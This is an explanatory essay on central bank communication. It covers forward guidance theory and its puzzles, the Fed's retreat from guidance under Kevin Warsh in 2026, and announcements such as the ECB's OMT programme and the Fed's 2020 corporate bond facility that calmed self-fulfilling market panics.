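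The central bank forecaster could publish a figure that differed from her real forecast to move inflation towards the target. Private forecasters gave the projections a lot of weight, and inflation and output became more stable. When interest rates were at zero, projections that were too optimistic greatly reduced the risk of a *deflationary spiral*, in which falling prices lead people to expect further falls. Projections that were pure noise did not reduce this risk, so the participants did not simply follow any number on the screen.

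A bank that exaggerates makes larger errors and may lose its influence. Ahrens and colleagues found that credibility mattered for the projections' success, although a bank did better if it gave up a little credibility. Their experiment lasted an hour or two, whereas a real central bank needs people to believe it for decades, and they may object more strongly to an exaggeration than to an honest mistake.

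In an experiment published in 2021, Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen found that participants agreed more closely on future inflation when they saw a central bank's projection as a single figure than when they saw it with a band around it. A band represents what the bank knows more accurately, but gives people less to coordinate on. With a single figure, everybody shares its errors, which is the drawback that Morris and Shin described.

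McMahon and Rholes, in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, found that participants gave too much weight to a central bank's recent accuracy, especially after it had forecast badly. In their model, this can make inflation last longer. When a bank has failed to foresee a burst of inflation and then forecasts that it will end, people discount the forecast and go on expecting high inflation. Their expectations keep inflation up, which makes the new forecast wrong too.

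### Governing through expectations

Sociologists and anthropologists have described the same practices as a way of governing. Douglas Holmes, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at several central banks, argued in *Economy of Words* (2014) that policymakers use forecasts and the stories around them to recruit the public. An inflation target works if firms and workers build it into prices and wages, so central bankers have to persuade them to do so. To do that, they also have to listen. The Bank of England's regional agents, for example, collect reports from local firms, which affect what the Bank says next.

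Benjamin Braun made a related argument about the ECB in *Governing the Future* (2015). In his view, the theory that expectations drive inflation gave central bankers a reason to measure and steer expectations. Muth assumed that people's forecasts agree with the economist's model, whereas Braun and Holmes describe central bankers who work to bring that agreement about. The rational projections in Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment produced such agreement on a small scale.

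The sociologist Timo Walter is more sceptical about how far such steering can go. His *Formalizing the Future* (2019) argues that central banks set out to govern expectations and became trapped in the indicators they used to do it. A central bank cannot see expectations directly, so it watches surveys and market prices, which come largely from people whose job is to watch the central bank. If investors believe that the bank will always return inflation to 2 per cent, bond prices will be consistent with 2 per cent. The bank may take this as proof that the public expects 2 per cent inflation, even if the shopkeepers setting next year's prices have never heard of the target.

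Morris and Shin had a similar worry about market prices, but Walter's argument applies to the whole method of governing by numbers. His case is strongest for households and small firms, and weakest for bond yields, which affect the cost of borrowing regardless of what anyone else believes. The laboratory results are not evidence against his argument, because the researchers put the projection on every participant's screen.

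## Forward guidance: forecasting and promising one's own actions

A central bank whose policy rate is near zero can still make statements about its future rates. Economists developed the argument for such *forward guidance* after Japan's policy rate fell almost to zero in the 1990s.

### A promise for after the slump

Most models that central banks use contain an equation for household spending. A high real interest rate gives people a reason to save now and spend later, so

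x = x′ − σ(r − r*).

Here x is this year's output, as a percentage distance from normal, and x′ is the output people expect next year. The real interest rate is r, and r* is the real rate that would keep output at its normal level. The parameter σ measures how strongly spending responds to the real interest rate, and is 1 in the examples below.

Suppose a slump holds r* at −4 per cent for two years, and it then returns to 1 per cent. People expect inflation of 2 per cent throughout. A policy rate of zero gives a real rate of −2 per cent, which is two points too high in each year of the slump. If output is back to normal in the third year, it is 2 per cent below normal in the second and 4 per cent below in the first.

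Now suppose the bank promises to keep its rate at zero in the third year too, when it would ordinarily set 3 per cent. If people believe it, output will be 3 per cent above normal that year. They spend more in anticipation, so output is 1 per cent above normal in the second year and only 1 per cent below in the first.

Paul Krugman argued in 1998 that the Bank of Japan had to "credibly promise to be irresponsible". In his model, extra money has an effect in a slump only if people expect the bank to let prices rise rather than withdraw the money afterwards. Expected inflation then lowers the real interest rate today.

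In the third year, however, the slump is over, the promise has already had its effect, and keeping it would overheat the economy. The bank would do better to set its rate at 3 per cent after all. People who foresee this will not believe the promise, and output in the first year will be 4 per cent below normal. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*.

In 2003, Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford worked out the best policy in a fuller model. That policy keeps the rate at zero for some time after the slump has ended, as in the example. To make this believable, they suggested targeting the price level instead of inflation. If prices should have risen from 100 to 104 over two years but have stayed at 100, the bank has to make up the missing 4 per cent, and everyone can see whether it does.

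Japan's own experience was less encouraging. In April 1999 the Bank of Japan said it would hold its rate at zero until fears of deflation had gone. It raised the rate in August 2000, while consumer prices were still falling, and was back at zero the following spring. The bank thought its condition had been met, but many economists disagreed.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

In August 2011 the Fed announced that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low interest rates at least through mid-2013. That could be a promise to keep rates low, or a forecast that the economy would be weak for two more years. Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues named the two kinds of statement in 2012. *Delphic* guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts what the bank will do. *Odyssean* guidance commits the bank to a future policy, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast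 so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

The same announcement can raise or lower output, depending on how people interpret it. In the example, the bank says that its rate will be zero in the third year. If people take this as a promise, first-year output rises from 4 per cent below normal to 1 per cent below. But they may conclude that the bank knows the slump will last a third year, with r* still at −4. Output is then 2 per cent below normal in the third year, 4 per cent below in the second and 6 per cent below in the first. Someone who thought the two interpretations equally likely would expect first-year output to be 3.5 per cent below normal, compared with 4 per cent if the bank had said nothing.

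Campbell and colleagues found signs of Delphic readings in American data. When a Fed announcement led investors to expect higher interest rates, private forecasters tended to lower their forecasts of unemployment, although higher rates should increase it. As a remedy, they favoured stating the conditions for keeping rates low. Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, wanted the Fed to keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7 per cent or inflation looked likely to exceed 3 per cent. In December 2012 the Fed adopted a version with thresholds of 6.5 and 2.5 per cent.

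### Five years ahead

The equation for spending has a strange implication. Next year's output depends on the year after in the same way, so one can substitute repeatedly until output returns to normal:

x = −σ × (the sum of all present and future gaps between r and r*).

Every gap has the same effect on output today, however distant it is. Suppose the bank announces that it will lower the real rate by one percentage point for a single quarter, five years from now, and leave it unchanged in every other quarter. One point at an annual rate is 0.25 per cent over a quarter, so output rises by 0.25 per cent today, as it would if the cut took place today.

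It also stays 0.25 per cent higher for all 21 quarters up to and including the cut, instead of for one. This affects inflation. In these models firms set prices by looking ahead, and

π = βπ′ + κx,

where π is inflation, π′ is the inflation they expect next quarter, κ measures how strongly output affects prices, and β is about 0.99. Inflation today therefore reflects all 21 quarters of higher output. Adding them up, with a little discounting, gives an effect about 19 times as large as that of a cut today. If the policy rate is stuck at zero in the meantime, the effect is larger still, because higher expected inflation lowers the real rate in each of those quarters.

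Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named this the *forward guidance puzzle* in 2012, after finding that a standard model greatly overstated the effects of the Fed's announcements. Few economists believe that a quarter of cheap credit five years away matters as much as one now. The equation gives the two equal weight because it assumes that households can borrow against income they will earn years from now, and that they work out that everyone else will spend more in the meantime and so raise their income.

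Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson dropped the first assumption in 2016. In their model, people cannot insure against losing income and cannot borrow freely. Someone who spends more today in response to a distant rate cut runs down savings that they may need before the cut arrives, so they hold back. A cut five years ahead then raises output today by about 40 per cent as much as in the standard model. They later showed that a small change to the equation gives nearly the same result:

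x = 0.97x′ − 0.75σ(r − r*).

Xavier Gabaix instead changed the assumption about how people forecast. In his model, they shrink every forecast towards normal by 15 per cent for each quarter they look ahead, so 0.85 replaces 0.97 and the 0.75 disappears. The table shows how much a rate cut lasting one quarter raises output today, compared with a cut today in the standard model.

| When the cut takes place | Standard model | Limited borrowing and insurance | Limited foresight |
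|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| In one year | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| In two years | 1 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| In five years | 1 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The first repair only partly solves the puzzle. Output is still higher for 21 quarters, though by less, and the effect on inflation of a cut five years ahead is about 14 times that of a cut today. Iván Werning also showed in 2015 that the result depends on when people face the most risk. If jobs become much less secure in recessions, a promised boom makes people feel safer, so they save less, and guidance can become more powerful than in the standard model.

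Limited foresight removes most of the effect, but Gabaix chose his figure of 15 per cent partly to fit the behaviour of inflation, and nobody has measured it directly. George-Marios Angeletos and Chen Lian reached a similar result in 2018 without assuming that anyone forecasts badly. If people are unsure whether others have heard the announcement or will act on it, they expect less extra spending from others, and this doubt grows with the horizon. All of these models still give central banks a reason to offer guidance one or two years ahead, the range they have mostly used.

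### What half an hour of trading reveals

Investors react strongly to central banks' words. In 2005, Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson measured how asset prices had moved in the half hour around the Fed's announcements since the early 1990s. Little other news arrives in half an hour, so the movements mostly reflect the announcements. The three economists separated surprises about the current policy rate from surprises about its future path, and found that the future path accounted for more than three-quarters of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year bond yields.

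In their most striking case, on 28 January 2004, the Fed left its rate unchanged, as expected. But it had said in its previous statement that low rates could last for "a considerable period", and now it said only that it could be patient. Two-year yields rose by about 0.2 points and five-year yields by about 0.25, the largest movements around any announcement they studied.

These movements show that investors changed their forecasts, but they don't show what investors learned. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) found that when a Fed announcement unexpectedly raised interest rates, private forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth. They attributed this to an *information effect*, in which people infer from a higher rate that the Fed has seen strength in the economy that they missed. If so, much guidance would be Delphic.

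Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered a simpler explanation in 2023. Suppose economists answer a survey at the start of the month, a strong employment report appears a week later, and the Fed then raises its rate by more than investors expected. In the next survey, economists forecast faster growth. They may have raised their forecasts because of the employment report, and the Fed may have reacted to the same report more strongly than investors expected. When Bauer and Swanson accounted for public news of this kind, the information effect largely disappeared. They also asked the forecasters, and most said they left their growth forecasts unchanged or lowered them after an unexpected rate increase.

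The evidence now favours Bauer and Swanson's view for the United States in ordinary times. The Chicago Fed's work on the dot plot also supports it, since investors seemed to learn from the plot mostly about how the Fed would behave. People may still sometimes take guidance as bad news, particularly during a crisis, when a central bank is most likely to know something alarming, but there are few crisis announcements to study.

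### The 7 per cent threshold and the year 2024

The Bank of England tried conditional guidance in August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became its governor. Its policy committee said it would not consider raising interest rates from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent. The Bank forecast that unemployment would take about three years to fall that far. The committee would drop the guidance if inflation or financial stability became a worry.

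Unemployment fell to the threshold in about eight months. The economy grew faster than the Bank had forecast, while output per worker hardly rose, so firms hired many more people. In February 2014, with unemployment just above the threshold, the committee replaced the threshold with a vaguer assurance that any interest rate rises would be gradual and limited. That June a member of parliament, Pat McFadden, compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend.

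The Bank had kept its word, since it had said it would reconsider its rate when unemployment reached 7 per cent and had never promised to raise it then. The rate did not rise until November 2017, so anyone who had expected low rates for three years was right. The failure was in choosing unemployment as the condition. Investors used it to predict the date of the first rise because the Bank had told them to, and the Bank forecast unemployment poorly.

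The Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance included a date as well as a condition. In November 2020 it cut its interest rate to 0.1 per cent and said it would not raise the rate until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2 to 3 per cent. From February 2021 it added that it did not expect that condition to be met until 2024 at the earliest. It reinforced the date by buying government bonds to hold the three-year yield at 0.1 per cent.

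Inflation rose much sooner. In late October 2021 investors sold the bond, the bank stopped defending its yield, and the yield jumped before the bank had formally abandoned the target. The bank first raised its rate in May 2022, and the rate reached 4.35 per cent by the end of 2023. Philip Lowe, the governor, apologised in November 2022 to people who had acted on what the bank said.

The Reserve Bank's review, published that month, concluded that the guidance had supported the economy early in the pandemic. But the public had focused on the date, which many took as a promise, and the condition on inflation had much less effect. The review also found that the board had concentrated too much on its central forecast and too little on the chance of a faster recovery. In future the bank would consider a wider range of outcomes and would not always give guidance.

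The bank had meant its date as a forecast and its condition as something closer to a commitment, but many listeners took the date as a commitment. In theory, a central bank would be tempted to break its promises, but in 2021 critics complained that the Fed kept its promises too long. The Fed had said in September 2020 that it would keep its rate near zero until the labour market was at full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent for some time. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz note in *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (Money and Banking, 2026) that the Fed's preferred measure of underlying inflation rose from 1.4 per cent in December 2020 to 3.5 per cent by the middle of 2021. The Fed began raising its rate in March 2022.

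### The Fed goes quiet

Kevin Warsh told senators in April 2026 that he did not believe in forward guidance, and he became the Fed's chair on 22 May. The committee's first statement under him, on 17 June, left the rate at 3.5–3.75 per cent and contained no guidance. It was 132 words long, compared with 341 in April, according to the AP (2026). Warsh explains in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) that some members thought guidance was wrong for the moment, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all.

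Warsh submitted no dot but encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs. Nine of the other 18 expected a rate rise by the end of the year. When a reporter pointed out that markets had taken this as forward guidance, Warsh answered that his colleagues had filled in their forms in pencil, with big erasers. According to Saphir, markets were by then pricing in a strong chance of a rise by September.

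He also announced five task forces, including one on communications, to report by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists the leaders of the communications task force as Peter Fisher, an American business school professor; Arminio Fraga, who once ran Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Cato Institute's *The State of Monetary Thinking* reports that King hoped in a 2022 speech that forward guidance, among other recent inventions, would become a footnote in monetary history.

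Warsh's main argument was that financial market prices are probably the most important information a central banker has, and that the Fed loses that information if prices only reflect what it has said. In July the committee voted 9 to 3 to hold its rate again, although bond yields had risen sharply since June. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), some of the increases were in about the top tenth of those in the past two decades. Warsh thought the reduction in guidance might be one reason, and welcomed it. He said investors were learning to "play the ball, not the referee".

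A single summer is too little evidence to tell whether Warsh was right. Inflation was high and the news was eventful, so yields might have risen anyway, and nine dots pointing to a rate rise were also a kind of guidance. Kitco's *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026) reports that Warsh, asked about surprising investors who expected a rise in September, said the Fed would not be constrained by market prices. In a newspaper column, *كيف توجه التوقعات أسعار الفائدة وسط آفاق غامضة*, Chris Giles called Warsh's attempt to say as little as possible in July a disaster that set off a violent market reaction, and wrote that Warsh seemed to be asking the public to trust the Fed without an explanation.

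### The case for saying less

Warsh (2026) made his fullest argument against forward guidance in normal times in *In Our Time*, a speech at the Jackson Hole conference on 28 August. He accepted that guidance had been essential in the 2008 financial crisis, when he helped to introduce it as a Fed governor. In normal times, he argued, it misleads people and constrains the Fed, because policymakers who have half-committed themselves to a path hesitate to leave it. He cited Christina and David Romer, who concluded in 2026 that the inflation of 2021 reinforced the view that guidance can hinder a quick response, and Engstrom's evidence that forecasters cling to old dot-plot projections.

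He also warned of a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which investors rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, and both miss what is happening in the economy. He cited Morris and Shin's 2002 paper, but it is weak support for silence about interest rates because its argument has an exception for a central bank's own intentions. The hall-of-mirrors concern comes from their later reply to Svensson.

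Even if the Fed gives no guidance, a two-year bond yield contains investors' forecast of its behaviour. If investors know that the Fed watches yields for information, they also have to guess how it will react to those yields. With less guidance, market prices may reflect more independent judgement, but the Fed would still have to separate investors' views of the economy from their views of the Fed.

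The argument from 2021 depends on why the Fed was late. If its policymakers saw the danger but felt bound by their guidance, Warsh's remedy is the right one. Money and Banking's chart of the Fed's projections suggests that they did not see it, because the median inflation forecast repeatedly followed actual inflation upwards with a lag. A committee that expects inflation to fall will wait even if it has promised nothing. Both explanations could be partly true, since the committee's guidance was to wait for full employment even after inflation had passed 2 per cent.

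### The case for saying more

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think that how the Fed would respond to events is what matters, and that the Fed publishes too little about it. The dots alone do not show this, and the Fed withholds the forecasts behind each dot for five years. They propose that the Fed publish each policymaker's forecasts and interest-rate path together, under the policymaker's name, along with the policymakers' responses to a few unusual scenarios.

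Bernanke has proposed a forecast by the Fed's staff that includes scenarios, while Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy want the policymakers to draw up the scenarios. All these proposals would tell people what the Fed would do if inflation rose, without predicting that it will. Investors could then adjust as soon as news of higher inflation arrived. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) insists that such a statement is neither a commitment nor a looser form of forward guidance.

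Warsh anticipated this in his speech, saying he wished economists understood the economy well enough to state a dependable rule, but that they do not, and that the factors that matter change over time. His objection is stronger against a formula than against scenarios, which need only show how policymakers are thinking now. He has also come close to stating a condition. *Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember* (2026), a preview on a German investment website, reports that in August and again in September he said the Fed must be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards the target clearly and fast enough. Underlying inflation then rose from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, so anyone who had listened could infer that rates were more likely to go up.

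### Colleagues who kept talking

The September rate rise was the Fed's first since 2023. Share prices rose at first, but half an hour into Warsh's press conference the S&P 500 was down 1 per cent, which the German preview attributes to his refusal to say anything about the next step. UBS, a Swiss bank, said that the September dots showed low rates while investors were trading on high ones, so investors were not simply following the dots.

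The committee held its rate in October, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voting for a rise. According to *Fed-Zinserhöhung* (2026), from the same German site, Lorie Logan then said publicly that she thought at least two more rises were necessary, Michael Barr said he expected further rises if the economy developed as he assumed, and Hammack said she wanted smaller, more frequent steps.

Christopher Waller was the most explicit, saying in November that the Fed should consider a rise of half a point in December if monthly underlying inflation for October did not fall from September's 0.3 per cent. Giles reports that two-year American yields rose as soon as the speech appeared. They rose further a few hours later, when the October figure came out at 0.3 per cent. At the same event Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that another British rise was likely in the near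 term but that the Bank should move gradually. British yields did not react.

Giles calls this an accidental natural experiment, though the two speeches differed in much more than style, since Waller had surprised people and Lombardelli had not. Still, Waller's statement was a good example of what Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want. He named a figure that everyone would soon see and said what he thought should follow from it, and investors used the figure when it came out. He also wanted any quarter-point rise in December to come with a clear signal about January, the kind of statement that Warsh rejects.

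If the chair says nothing, investors still look to the votes, the dots and the speeches of the other 18 policymakers, none of whom speaks for the committee. Tim Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, agrees with Warsh that published forecasts had begun to constrain the committee, but thinks Warsh managed the change very poorly.

### A prize for the other side

On 12 October the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2026 economics prize to Robert Hall and Woodford for their work on what it called the "microfoundations" of policies to stabilise the economy. The Academy's press release, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026), explains that households and firms look ahead when they save or set prices, so governments and central banks can influence the economy by communicating their plans. The spending equation at the start of this section descends from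 Hall's 1978 paper on how far people's current consumption already reflects their expectations.

KSL (2026) quotes Woodford saying that more explicit statements about future interest rates were "an important part of the policy response" from 2009 onwards, and names Warsh as a notable sceptic. The two men agree about that period but differ about normal times, when a central bank can simply change its rate. Woodford's theory implies that expected future rates matter in normal times too, but not that a bank must announce them, since a public that understood how the bank behaved could work them out.

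How well the public can do so may matter more from now on, because the Fed will decide less often. Kim (2026) describes the calendar that the Fed published on 12 November. The Fed will still meet eight times in 2027, but in October it will discuss only strategy, without voting on rates or issuing a statement. The last decision of the year moves from December to mid-November, and the next will come in late January 2028. From 2028 the Fed will make six decisions a year. The calendar no longer has asterisks marking the meetings with new projections, although the Fed has not said that it will stop publishing projections.

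Warsh argues that policymakers need time to think about larger questions, and wider gaps between meetings would also give them two months of data to weigh before each decision. Former officials worry about combining longer gaps with silence. In *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (Kelty, 2026), William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, says that a committee that meets very often can get by with saying little, but "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter". Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, added that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices. The Fed might then need larger rate changes or emergency meetings.

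Investors entered December expecting a rate rise. *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), another article on the German site, reports that two prediction markets put the chance of a rise to 4.00–4.25 per cent on 9 December at about 97 per cent. Warsh could take this as evidence that investors can read the economy without his help. But they had also heard from Waller, Logan and the others, and seen 16 dots in September that pointed to at least one more rise. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that on 3 December President Donald Trump again called for lower rates, after describing a phone call from Warsh that morning. When a chair gives no guidance, the public has less basis for judging whether such calls have any influence. The communications task force still had until the end of the year to propose what to do with the dots.

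## Announcements that end a panic

Forward guidance usually moves interest rates by fractions of a percentage point. An announcement can do much more when people are in the worse of two equilibria, because it may stop forecasts of the worse one from coming true. Deposit insurance protects a sound bank from a run in this way. Governments that borrow face a similar danger.

### How fear of default can cause default

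Calvo (1988) showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* that government debt can produce several equilibria, and that everyone forecasts correctly in each. Ayres, Navarro and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sovereign Default* that in the bad equilibria, high interest rates make default likely, which in turn keeps interest rates high.

Suppose a government has to borrow 100 for a year to repay old debts. Next year it can raise at most 120, or 105 if there is a recession, which has a 5 per cent chance. If it owes more than it can raise, it defaults and lenders get nothing. Lenders can earn 2 per cent elsewhere, so they want to earn the same on average from this loan.

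Lenders who think the government is safe charge 2 per cent. It then owes 102, which it can pay even in a recession. Lenders who expect it to default in a recession charge 7.4 per cent, because they need 102/0.95 = 107.4 to make up for the risk. The government cannot pay that much in a recession, so their forecast also comes true. Whether both forecasts can come true depends on how much the government has to borrow.

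| Amount borrowed | Owed at 2 per cent | Owed at 7.4 per cent | Does it default in a recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 96.9 | 102.0 | No |
| 100 | 102.0 | 107.4 | Only if lenders expect it to |
| 105 | 107.1 | 112.7 | Yes |

Let f be the chance of default that lenders expect, in per cent. For a government that borrows 100, the feedback function is

R(f) = 0 if f < 2.9, R(f) = 5 if 2.9 < f < 15, and R(f) = 100 if f > 15.

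If lenders think the chance of default is above 15 per cent, they want more than the 120 that the government can pay, so no interest rate satisfies them. Nobody lends, and the government defaults at once because it cannot repay its old debts. Economists call this a *rollover crisis*.

### A buyer who never has to buy

Now suppose the central bank promises to buy any amount of the bonds at an interest rate of 3 per cent. The government will never owe more than 103, so it can pay even in a recession. Lenders who know this have no reason to ask for 7.4 per cent, and competition between them brings the rate down to 2. They can then sell their bonds for more in the market than to the central bank, so the central bank buys nothing.

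The promise has to be large enough. If the central bank would buy only 50, and lenders charged 7.4 per cent on the rest, the government would owe 51.5 + 53.7 = 105.2 and would still default in a recession, so the lenders' fear would be justified. If the central bank would buy 60, the government would owe 104.7 and would not default even in a recession.

Calvo suggested a ceiling on the interest rate as one remedy. If the government refuses to pay more than 4 per cent, it owes at most 104 on a loan of 100 and can always pay. But investors may still refuse to lend, so a ceiling doesn't prevent a rollover crisis. A buyer of last resort prevents both a rollover crisis and a self-fulfilling rise in interest rates.

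If the government has to borrow 105, the same promise would not prevent a default in a recession, because the government would owe 108.2 even at 3 per cent. Private lenders would want 7.4 per cent to take that risk, so they would leave all the bonds to the central bank, which would bear the loss if the government defaulted.

### The summer of 2012

De Grauwe and Ji (2015) argue in *Has the Eurozone Become Less Fragile?* that euro area countries are especially exposed to such panics because their governments borrow in a currency they do not control. A country with its own currency has a central bank that can lend to the government in a crisis.

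A panic can also damage the economy before any default. A country's *spread* is the gap between its government's borrowing cost and Germany's. In 19 European countries between 2000 and 2014, a rise of one percentage point in the spread led the government to raise taxes or cut spending by about 0.6 per cent of GDP the next year. Governments outside the euro area responded about as strongly to a given rise, but their spreads rose less. Cuts during a recession make it worse, which gives lenders more reason to worry.

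The crisis began in Greece, Ireland and Portugal in 2010 and spread to Italy and Spain. The ECB bought more than €200 billion of government bonds in 2010–12, but described these purchases as limited. According to several studies, the purchases kept yields lower than they would otherwise have been, but the crisis continued.

On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told investors in London that within its mandate the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and that this would be enough. Draghi (2012), in *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, named no instrument but explained why he thought the ECB had the authority to act. Lenders were increasingly charging governments for *convertibility* risk, the risk that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency. He considered these charges to be within the ECB's mandate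 to the extent that they prevented monetary policy from working or had nothing to do with the borrower itself.

On 2 August Draghi said the ECB might buy government bonds. On 6 September it announced the terms of a programme called *Outright Monetary Transactions* (OMT):

- The ECB set no limit in advance on how much it would buy.
- It would buy only bonds with up to three years left to run.
- It would not claim repayment ahead of other bondholders. Otherwise, each purchase would have left less for the remaining lenders in a default, and given them another reason to sell.
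- The government concerned would first have to accept the conditions of a European rescue programme. Without conditions, a government with a guaranteed price for its bonds would be tempted to borrow more, as if it went from 100 to 105 in the example.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured the percentage-point change in two-year government bond yields on the day of each announcement and the day after.

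| Announcement | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 July: Draghi's London remarks | −1.07 | −1.20 |
| 2–3 August: possible bond purchases | −0.69 | −0.87 |
| 6–7 September: terms of the programme | −0.24 | −0.27 |

Two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points in total in both Italy and Spain, and more than half of the fall came before any programme existed. German and French two-year yields barely changed. Ten-year yields fell by about 0.8 points in Italy and 1.15 in Spain. When the economists accounted for 151 kinds of economic news, the estimated falls in two-year yields were only slightly smaller, at 1.75 points in Italy and 2.09 in Spain. Yields did not rebound over the following days.

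Altavilla and colleagues also estimated that the announcements would raise GDP after three years by about 1.5 per cent in Italy and 2 per cent in Spain. That estimate is less certain, because they assumed that the fall in two-year yields would last all three years. Even with that assumption, they put the chance that the announcements would raise GDP at all at about 80 per cent.

By August 2014, no country had asked to use the programme. The ECB had still bought nothing under it when Bocola and Dovis (2019) examined the effects of the announcements in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*.

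### Panic or weak finances

If a programme lowers yields by 2 percentage points without being used, it seems to have ended a panic. De Grauwe and Ji (2012) had already argued in *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone* that there had been a panic. They found that much of the rise in spreads in Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain in 2010–11 was unconnected to the growth of those countries' debts, and attributed it to self-fulfilling fear. In the published version, of the same title, they wrote only that the rise was "associated with" such fear. The weaker wording is justified because they measured panic as the part of the rise that their indicators of public finances did not explain, which raises the same identification problem as the American bank failures of 1933.

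Bocola and Dovis looked for evidence in the Italian government's own decisions. A government that fears a rollover crisis should borrow for longer periods, so that less debt falls due at once. In their model, a government whose problem is a weak economy should borrow for shorter periods, because lenders charge less when they know that it must soon borrow again and so has more reason to keep its finances in order.

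The average time to repayment of Italy's debt fell by about 0.2 years during 2011. Without this fact, Bocola and Dovis's model explained the jump in Italian spreads that year mostly by fear of a rollover crisis, but it also implied that the average time to repayment should have risen by half a year. With the fact included, this fear explained on average only 13 per cent of Italian spreads between 2008 and 2012.

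They then asked how far Italian spreads would have fallen if the OMT announcements had removed all risk of rollover crises and done nothing else. The table shows the change in the spread, in percentage points, since the second quarter of 2012.

| Quarter | Actual change | Change if only rollover risk had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2012 | −0.88 | −1.69 |
| First quarter of 2013 | −1.37 | −1.10 |
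| Second quarter of 2013 | −2.15 | +0.60 |

Italy's economy was getting worse, so spreads should have been higher by the spring of 2013 than before Draghi spoke. They were more than 2 percentage points lower. Bocola and Dovis conclude that investors also expected the ECB to bail Italy out. If investors think the ECB will pay more for bonds than they are worth in a future crisis, they will pay more for them today, even if the ECB never buys any. The lack of purchases therefore doesn't prove that the crisis was only a panic.

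Their figure of 13 per cent probably understates the role of panic. It is an average, and by the second quarter of 2012 the share in their model was about 30 per cent, or 0.75 points out of 2.5. It also covers only the risk of a rollover crisis in the next quarter. When they removed the risk at every future date, the model's spread at first fell by 1.69 points, about twice the actual fall. The model also could not explain the jump in spreads in late 2011, which they treated as measurement error.

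Bocola and Dovis say that their analysis does not address the loop Calvo described, in which high interest rates themselves cause the default. Their model also leaves out the risk Draghi had emphasised, that Italy would leave the euro. Their result is therefore good evidence that fear of a rollover crisis was not the main cause of Italy's high spreads, but much weaker evidence that other kinds of self-fulfilling fear were unimportant. Italy was also not one of the four countries in De Grauwe and Ji's finding.

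### Fifteen billion dollars of corporate bonds

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to sell even safe corporate bonds. Haddad, Moreira and Muir found in *When Selling Becomes Viral* that *investment-grade* bonds, those of firms with good credit ratings, were priced lower than the cost of insuring against default could explain. Bond funds also traded for less than the bonds they held. The discount was larger for safer bonds, whereas fear of default alone would have hit riskier bonds hardest.

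On 23 March the Fed announced that it would buy investment-grade corporate bonds. Haddad and colleagues report that spreads on these bonds fell, especially for safer bonds and those closer to maturity, while the bonds of riskier firms hardly reacted. On 9 April the Fed extended its plan to some riskier bonds, and spreads fell on both investment-grade and riskier bonds.

Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2023) estimate in *Whatever It Takes?* that the announcement raised the value of corporate bonds by between $500 billion and $1 trillion. The Fed eventually bought less than $15 billion, so the estimated gain was at least $33 for each dollar it spent. To explain this, they compared option prices before and after the announcement and estimated how much support investors expected in each possible future. A put option pays out only if an asset's price falls below a set level, so its price reflects what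 investors expect in bad outcomes.

If corporate bond prices would otherwise have fallen by 30 per cent, investors expected the Fed to raise them by 35 per cent from that lower level, leaving a fall of only 5.5 per cent. If prices would have risen by 10 per cent anyway, investors expected the Fed to add only about 1 per cent. At least half of the recovery in prices came from support that investors expected if things got worse. Haddad and colleagues estimate that this support was five times what investors expected in the median case.

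If each dollar of purchases has the same effect in good times and bad, these figures imply that the Fed would have bought about 30 times as much after a 30 per cent fall. That is up to about $450 billion, within the $750 billion maximum it had announced. Investors may therefore have expected a large programme that proved unnecessary. Alternatively, the promise may have ended a panic in which investors sold because they expected others to sell. Most of the effect came from a lower chance of extreme gaps between bond prices and the underlying risks, which fits both explanations.

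The promise also seems to have kept affecting markets after the programme ended. Corporate bond spreads stayed lower than share option prices would suggest, and became less sensitive to changes in those prices. Haddad and colleagues warn that this could encourage firms and investors to take more risk.

### The Swiss franc floor

A promise to buy without limit can also fail. In 2011, investors worried about the euro bought Swiss francs. The euro fell from about 1.25 francs at the start of the year to little more than one franc in August, which made Swiss exports expensive. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and was prepared to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities. The euro rose to 1.20 francs almost at once.

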